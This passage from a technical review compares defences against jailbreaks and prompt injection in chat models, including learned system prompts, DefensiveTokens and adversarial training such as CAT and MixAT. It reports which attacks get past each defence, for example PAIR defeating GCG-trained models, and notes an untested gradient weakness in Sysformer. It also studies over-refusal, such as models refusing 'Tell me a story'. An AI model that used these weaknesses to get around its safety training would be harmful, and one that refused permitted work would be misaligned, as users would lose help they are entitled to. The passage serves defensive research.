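| Zephyr-7B | 33 / 7 (1.0) | 40 / 7 (1.2) | 93 / 17 (2.3) | 87 / 3 (2.7) |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 / 70 (1.6) | 100 / 57 (2.0) | 90 / 7 (2.6) | 97 / 10 (2.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 / 30 (2.6) | 100 / 30 (2.6) | 97 / 3 (3.3) | 97 / 10 (2.9) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 / 3 (0.4) | 17 / 3 (0.7) | 90 / 20 (2.0) | 60 / 17 (1.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 83 / 13 (2.0) | 87 / 13 (2.1) | 100 / 10 (3.4) | 100 / 23 (2.8) |

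Sysformer raised $d'$ on every model, by 1.2 on average, so it does more than make the model stricter. On Llama-2, which refused 70% of safe requests with the written prompt, it removed nearly all the needless refusals but also a tenth of the justified ones. On Zephyr and Phi, which refused few requests to begin with, needless refusals rose by 10 and 17 points, respectively.

The test set is small, with 30 harmful and 30 safe requests, so each request changes a score by 3.3 points. The search allowed up to 256 combinations of loss weights and training settings, and the best one differed between models. If Sharma and colleagues chose it on the test set, the results are somewhat inflated.

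They conclude that Sysformer matches or beats LoRA, but in their figures LoRA is ahead in five of ten comparisons, Sysformer in four, and one is a tie. They rank methods by the difference between the two refusal rates, on JailbreakBench and on StrongREJECT, a second set of harmful requests. For Zephyr on JailbreakBench, they list LoRA's difference as 73 points, although the two rates give 83.

The fixed vectors look like an undertrained baseline. On Llama-3.1 they gave exactly the same refusal rates as the written prompt. The published algorithm makes one update per epoch, for at most 20 epochs, with a learning rate of at most 0.0001. If the experiments followed it, each number in the fixed vectors could change by only about 0.002, whereas changes that small across all of a network's weights can add up to a large change in its output. Yang and Liu's prefixes were also slow to train.

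Other results suggest a fixed sequence can do much more. In Mo and colleagues' tests, DRO, an earlier method for learning a fixed system prompt, cut the average attack success rate on Vicuna from 70.8% to 10.0%. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) puts a few learned vectors in front of a frozen model's input to stop it from following instructions hidden in the documents it reads. On Llama-3-8B, these vectors cut the success rate of simple injections from 51.4% to 0.5% with no loss of answer quality. Against GCG, which optimises the attack text, the rate fell from 94.7% to 37.5%, compared with 2 to 5% for methods that update the weights. A fixed prefix therefore seems able to stop ready-made attacks but is much less effective against optimised ones.

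#### What Sysformer costs

Sysformer is small compared with the chat model, but probably not compared with LoRA. If its four attention layers each have the usual four square matrices, the version for a model with 4,096-number embeddings has about 268 million parameters. LoRA at the rank Sharma and colleagues used has about 40 million if it covers every matrix in Llama-2-7B. Sharma and colleagues don't report the total training time. Training Sysformer requires passing the gradient back through the whole frozen model, and memory limits restricted their tests to models with at most 8 billion parameters.

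Sysformer runs once per request at inference. Its measured overhead on JailbreakBench was 22 to 27 seconds, but the overhead with the fixed vectors, which need no computation of their own, was 22 to 30 seconds. Most of the overhead must therefore come from something other than the rewriting, which added at most half a second. Longer prompts would increase the overhead.

The evidence on general ability is limited. Sharma and colleagues measured it with BERTScore, which rates how closely an answer matches a reference in wording and meaning. The score fell from 0.849 to 0.841 on Llama-2 and rose from 0.833 to 0.847 on Llama-3.1. BERTScore would detect severe damage to a model but might well miss a modest loss in reasoning.

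The same 100 safe requests also appear in both benchmarks, because StrongREJECT has none of its own. When Sharma and colleagues trained Sysformer on one benchmark and tested it on the other, it refused 93 to 100% of the harmful requests, which is good evidence that it can refuse harmful requests it wasn't trained on. Because the safe requests were shared, the test provides little evidence about how often Sysformer would needlessly refuse unfamiliar safe requests.

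#### Attacks on Sysformer

The basic version gave no real protection against jailbreaks. When Sharma and colleagues applied 16 ready-made attack strategies to the harmful test requests, it refused about as often as the baselines. They then added examples of six strategies to the training data and ran a wider test, which included 22 strategies not used in training. Against these 22, the retrained versions refused an average of 48% of requests on Zephyr, 53% on Phi, 67% on Llama-2 and 73% on Mistral. These rates are about as high as for the strategies seen in training, so the defence generalises, but many attacks still succeed.

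Sharma and colleagues report no attack optimised against Sysformer itself. They acknowledge that letting the user's message influence the system prompt could create a new weakness, but expect it to be hard to exploit. It is probably easier than that, because $\hat{S}$ comes from two rounds of ordinary attention, so one backward pass gives the exact gradient. With test-time tuning, by contrast, the attacker has to approximate the gradient, because the tuning is itself an optimisation. Evaluators could run a standard gradient-based attack on the complete Sysformer system, and PAT's results suggest that attack success rates would rise, perhaps by a lot.

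### Other ways to adapt to the request

A learned string at the end of the input can also adapt to the request, since its activations depend on everything before it. Sharma and colleagues tried placing five learned vectors after the user's message. On three of the five models, these separated harmful from safe requests better than the fixed vectors in front, though never as well as Sysformer. But for prompt injection, *DefensiveTokens* found that vectors at the start worked far better than vectors at the end.

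*System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* (2026) reverses Sysformer's direction of attention. It adds layers inside the frozen model that attend to the system prompt, so that the prompt's influence does not fade in a long conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method preserved general ability substantially better than LoRA. It helped most with explicit constraints, long conversations and attacks that fill the prompt with many examples, and less with some kinds of prompt injection. *SAID* (2025) uses a validation set to pick a written safety prefix from a fixed pool, which requires no gradients.

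Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, rewrite the user's message rather than the system prompt. A small language model, with up to 410 million weights, first learns to turn jailbreak prompts back into the plain requests behind them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when the frozen chat model refuses the rewritten harmful requests and answers the harmless ones well. The training prompts came from attacks on the undefended model.

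The rewriter also keeps learning during use. Whenever the chat model refuses a request, the system treats the request as harmful and trains the rewriter to make such refusals more likely. This targets attackers who try many small variations of a rejected prompt. Even without this learning, the rewriter reduced the harmfulness score assigned by the classifier Llama Guard from 0.69 to 0.43 under PAIR. Under a different attack also called AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.40 without learning during use and to 0.23 with it.

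The rule treats needless and justified refusals alike, so if the chat model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about overdoses, the update makes it more likely to refuse the next one. To counter this, Kaneko and colleagues replay known harmless requests and penalise large changes to the rewriter. They report better answers to harmless requests than without the defence, but they measured answer quality by perplexity, which shows how well the chat model predicts a reference answer. Counting needless refusals before and after a long stream of sensitive but harmless questions would test for the problem more directly.

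## Adversarial training of chat models in embedding space

A learned prefix doesn't change a chat model's weights, and optimised attacks often defeat it. Adversarial training changes the weights, or adds LoRA matrices to them, so that the model refuses a harmful request even when it includes an attack string. Early versions searched for these strings during training. Continuous adversarial training instead perturbs the request's embeddings, which takes far less computation.

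### Training on searched strings

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) introduced R2D2, a method that trains a chat model on GCG attacks. One full GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU, so running eight new attacks for each of 500 training updates would take more than 1,300 GPU hours.

R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attacked prompts. At each update it draws eight of them, improves each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The loss has three terms, which lower the probability of the harmful reply, raise the probability of a fixed refusal, and reward good answers in ordinary conversations.

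Training still took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU hours. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, whose rewritten requests look very different from GCG strings.

### Gradient steps instead of a search

The continuous method, CAT, comes from Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. For a harmful request $x$ with embeddings $E(x)$, the attacker looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful reply $y_h$ most probable:

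$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(y_h \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

The attacker takes ten gradient steps. In the 7B models, each token's embedding can move by 5 to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. The defender then minimises

$$-\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \log \frac{p_\theta(y_s \mid E(x) + \delta^*)}{p_\theta(y_h \mid E(x) + \delta^*)} \right] - \mathbb{E}\left[ \log p_\theta(y \mid x') \right]$$

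where $y_s$ is a fixed refusal and $y$ is a good answer to an ordinary request $x'$. The first term is for safety and the second for utility. Training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

The safety term needs a limit because each tenfold drop in the probability of the harmful reply lowers the loss by another $2.3\alpha$, however unlikely that reply already is. By contrast, once a refusal is almost certain, making it more likely barely lowers the loss. Models trained too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore uses a cutoff, usually at a log-probability of −5, or a probability of about 0.7%.

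A variant called CAPO doesn't need ordinary examples. Its loss is $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, where $h$ is how much training has raised the log-ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's above the original model's value. With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, where the probability ratio is about seven times its original value, and raising the ratio further increases the loss.

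On Mistral-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% and AutoDAN's from 65% to 0%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On Gemma-2B, CAPO cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 17.5%. The same training without perturbations lowered it by only 2.5 points, so the perturbations caused nearly all of the drop. Training with one attack step instead of ten worked at least as well against GCG, but scores on general tests fell slightly more.

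### How much computation it saves

R2D2 appears to train all the weights. CAT and CAPO freeze the model's weights, store them at four-bit precision, and train only LoRA matrices added to every linear layer. Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward passes for each method.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Training updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
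| Total passes | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
| Seconds per update on one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

They report a 299-fold saving, which is the ratio of R2D2's total to CAPO's; for CAT, it would be 708-fold. But R2D2's total assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight. With those settings, the same formula gives R2D2 about 10.4 million passes, which is 44 times CAT's total and 19 times CAPO's.

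Measured times suggest a smaller saving. *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) reports retraining CAT on Zephyr-7B in about 13 GPU hours, a tenth of the 128 hours for R2D2. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT's training should have taken 42 minutes, so the saving depends heavily on the implementation.

### Why robustness to perturbed embeddings can carry over to tokens

Replacing a token usually moves its embedding by much more than 5% of the embedding's length, so CAT's training doesn't cover the attacks it has to stop. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG were strongly correlated across models ($r = 0.99$), but the published p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

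Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a much simpler model, which has an embedding matrix $W$ and one layer of linear attention. Each prompt contains $N$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a new input $x_q$, and the model has to predict $w^\top x_q$. Because $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, the model must infer it from the examples.

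During training, the attacker can shift the embedding of every example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, the attacker shifts the last $M$ inputs directly, each by up to $\rho$, to simulate an adversarial suffix.

The mechanism is easiest to see when each input is a single number with variance 1 and the prompt is long. Fu and Wang's solution then reduces to approximately

$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \epsilon^2} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i y_i \right) x_q$$

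where $\sigma$ is the factor by which the embedding stretches the input. The average in brackets is an estimate of $w$. A larger $\epsilon$ in training makes the fraction smaller, so the model reacts less to its examples. It therefore also reacts less to an attacker's changes, whether these affect the embeddings or the inputs.

Suppose $w = 2$ and $x_q = 1$, so the right answer is 2, and the attacker can shift the average by 5 either way. Without adversarial training, the model answers 2 on clean input and 7 or −3 under attack, an error of 5. With $\epsilon = \sigma$, it answers 1 on clean input and 3.5 or −1.5 under attack, so the largest error falls to 3.5. With a huge $\epsilon$, it always answers about 0. Its error is then about 2 at most, but it has stopped using the examples, much like a chat model that resists every attack by refusing every request.

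In the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left( \frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2) \sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} \right) + O(1)$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which $W$ stretches inputs in different directions. The first term falls as $\epsilon$ grows. The second does not, which leaves room for the errors that a less responsive model makes on clean input.

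The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a particular starting point for training, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also analyses training on a simpler upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself. A real chat model has many nonlinear layers, and its attacker chooses whole tokens instead of shifting numbers slightly. The theorem therefore shows how robustness can carry over from embeddings to inputs, but not how much carries over in a chat model.

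### A penalty on uneven singular values

The bound also suggests a way to improve CAT. Take $\epsilon = 0.5$ and an embedding matrix with two singular values. If both are 1, the fraction $\sum_i \sigma_i^4 / (\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4)$ is 1.9. If they are 1.4 and 0.2, it is 60, although the sum of their squares is the same. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty on uneven singular values to CAT's loss:

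$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$$

Here $\bar{\sigma}$ is their mean. Both CAT and ER-CAT train LoRA matrices on the embedding layer and on the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights. Computing the penalty made training 9 to 36% slower.

Fu and Wang tested the models on 100 harmful requests. Four of the attacks add optimised suffixes (GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a version of AutoDAN), and two rewrite the request (DeepInception and PAIR). Utility is the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for answer length. Each cell below lists the results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order.

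| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Average over six attacks (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 60.1 / 7.6 / 10.9 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 59.8 / 4.9 / 5.8 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 21.2 / 12.4 / 5.7 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
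| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 20.5 / 2.1 / 2.5 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 53.8 / 12.5 / 9.0 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 21.7 / 6.1 / 6.3 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

The results for ER-CAT are more mixed than Fu and Wang's conclusion that it gives a better trade-off between robustness and utility. On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT kept much more utility, but attacks succeeded somewhat more often. On Llama-2 and Qwen, it was more robust but lost a little utility. It made little difference on Gemma. On Llama-3.1, it lost 16 points of utility and was no more robust on average.

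ER-CAT also put only a fifth as much weight on the safety term as CAT did ($\alpha = 0.1$ versus $\alpha = 0.5$), which alone could explain its higher utility on Vicuna and Mistral. Changing $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect. The published tests do not include a run with $\alpha = 0.1$ and no penalty, which would show whether the singular values matter. The Llama-2 result is the best evidence that they do, because attack success more than halved despite the lower safety weight.

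### Starting from real attacked prompts

CAT's perturbations stay close to the original request, while a jailbreak can reword it completely. MixAT, the method of Dékány and colleagues, perturbs the embeddings of reworded requests as well. In half of the training batches, it first rewrites the request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then takes gradient steps from there:

$$\hat{x} = E(x') + \delta, \qquad x' \in R(x), \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

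where $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions. The other batches perturb the plain request, as CAT does. Like CAT, MixAT trains LoRA matrices.

The table shows how often at least one of seven attacks succeeded on a request, which is a better estimate of the danger than the success rate of any single attack. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. MT-bench scores are out of 100 here, and all other figures are percentages.

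| Model | Defence | Any of seven attacks | GCG | XSTest requests answered | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100.0 | 85.0 | 98.8 | 61.4 |
| | R2D2 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 33.6 | 50.2 |
| | CAT | 67.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| | Rewritten requests only | 77.5 | 55.0 | 94.0 | 54.1 |
| | MixAT | 15.0 | 12.5 | 74.0 | 54.3 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 7.5 | 2.5 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 90.0 | 47.5 | 98.0 | 73.3 |
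| | CAT | 82.5 | 7.5 | 48.4 | 65.7 |
| | Rewritten requests only | 70.0 | 52.5 | 84.4 | 58.6 |
| | MixAT | 25.0 | 22.5 | 40.0 | 55.6 |
| | MixAT with GCG | 15.0 | 2.5 | 47.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 100.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 85.4 |
| | CAT | 82.5 | 12.5 | 42.0 | 72.4 |
| | MixAT | 7.5 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 70.3 |

MixAT was far more robust than CAT to a mixture of attacks. It also beat the learned prompts from the previous section, which left the combined attack success rate on Llama-3 at 72.5% (PAT) and 100% (RPO). Training on rewritten requests and perturbed embeddings in separate batches was less effective than combining them. It left the combined rate at 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama-3.

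The attacks have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues generated all of them on the original model before training, the combined rate roughly doubled on both Zephyr and Llama-3.

These rates come from 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. A rate of 15% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 29%. The gap between MixAT and CAT is much too large to be due to chance, but the gain from adding GCG is less certain.

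Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, compared with $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT was cheaper than CAT because it made 300 updates instead of 760, although each update took about 50% longer. Adding GCG strings to 10% of the training prompts raised MixAT's cost to $80, even with a shortened GCG search.

The larger drawback is reduced helpfulness. Llama-3 trained with MixAT refused 60% of the harmless XSTest requests and lost nearly 18 points on MT-bench. MixAT left Zephyr more helpful than CAT did but Llama-3 less helpful, so it offers the better trade-off only for some models.

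### Helpfulness and needless refusal

Common benchmarks such as MMLU can miss this damage because they usually present questions without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model can therefore refuse nearly everything in a chat and still score well. They found that R2D2's model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request began with "Could you please". The harmful training requests were mostly commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands.

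CAT reduces this problem but does not remove it. With the chat template on, R2D2's model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, a Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, and the undefended Zephyr refused none.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the problem while training Mistral-7B with R2D2, using LoRA. They tested each checkpoint with a fixed set of GCG strings and with new ones optimised against that checkpoint, and rated its answers to 60 harmless prompts. The figures are percentages.

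| Update | Fixed GCG attacks | New GCG attacks | XSTest requests refused | Clearly helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 | 15.0 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 25.0 |

The checkpoint that stopped every attack was useless, and the model became more vulnerable as it became more helpful. At the end of training, new GCG attacks succeeded ten times as often as in Mazeika and colleagues' test of the original R2D2. Training LoRA matrices instead of all the weights might partly explain the difference, but this was a single run and other settings may have differed.

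Several methods try to improve the trade-off. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average safety loss with

$$T \log \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i / T} \right)$$

plus a small term that helps set $T$. If four examples have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the last gets 95% of the weight when $T = 1$ and 33% when $T = 10$. An ordinary average would give it 25%.

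On Mistral-7B, WARDEN cut the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% when used with CAPO, and from 10.0% to 5.6% when used with CAT, with similar compute. On Llama-3-8B, one version cut CAT's rate from 6.3% to zero, but the model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests. A version that recalculated $T$ at every update cut the rate only to 4.5% but kept utility close to CAT's. The four attacks did not include PAIR or TAP, which are among the most effective against CAT.

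Models that resist optimised strings can still comply when the user translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to the narrow range of training requests. They start from a harmful reply and use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position, to write prompts that might have led to it. They generate 1,000 prompts per harmful behaviour, keep the 16 most effective and apply CAT to them. To protect helpfulness, they penalise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on ordinary requests. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods.

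With LoRA, a developer can also adjust the trade-off without retraining by multiplying the update by a constant $\lambda$, so that the weights become $W_0 + \lambda BA$. On Zephyr, Dékány and colleagues found that values between 0.5 and 1 kept MixAT's robustness with little loss of utility, while values above 1 made the model refuse too much. A developer could therefore test several values on harmless requests like those the system will receive.

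### The attacker's computing budget

Robustness figures also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Xhonneux and colleagues list PAIR's success rate as 60% against the released R2D2 model and 10% against their own Zephyr model. Dékány and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the released CAT model. Both used about 40 HarmBench requests, so differences in how they ran or judged the attack probably explain most of the gap.

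Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring how much computation an attack needs instead of its success rate at one fixed budget. For each attack, they plot the share of requests on which it has succeeded against the computation used, then read off the computation needed to reach 50% success. A round of GCG takes a lot of computation because it tests 128 candidate strings, while a round of PAIR needs only one reply each from the target, an attacking model and a judge.

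This distinction matters because safety training can make one attack harder and another easier. The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version given further safety training by reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the computation needed for 50% success, in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after ten rounds.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With further safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Not reached, 36% | 189.0, 67% |
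| PAIR | 31.3, 98% | 44.8, 75% |
| Prompt templates | 21.2, 86% | 24.5, 83% |

The extra training made PAIR require more resources but made GCG much more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used natural-language attacks, while GCG finds strings unlike anything in the training data.

CAT has the opposite weakness. In Dékány and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, GCG succeeded against only 7.5% of requests, but PAIR succeeded against 70%. PAIR also needed only about a tenth of GCG's computation to reach 50% success on the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Resistance to GCG therefore offers little protection if the attacker can switch to PAIR.

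Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test any model adversarially trained in embedding space, and they did not adapt their attacks to the defences. They also stopped each attack after ten rounds, whereas Dékány and colleagues ran GCG for 500. Applying Ehghaghi and colleagues' measure to CAT and MixAT with much larger attack budgets would show whether these methods make every attack take more effort or only those that resemble their training data.
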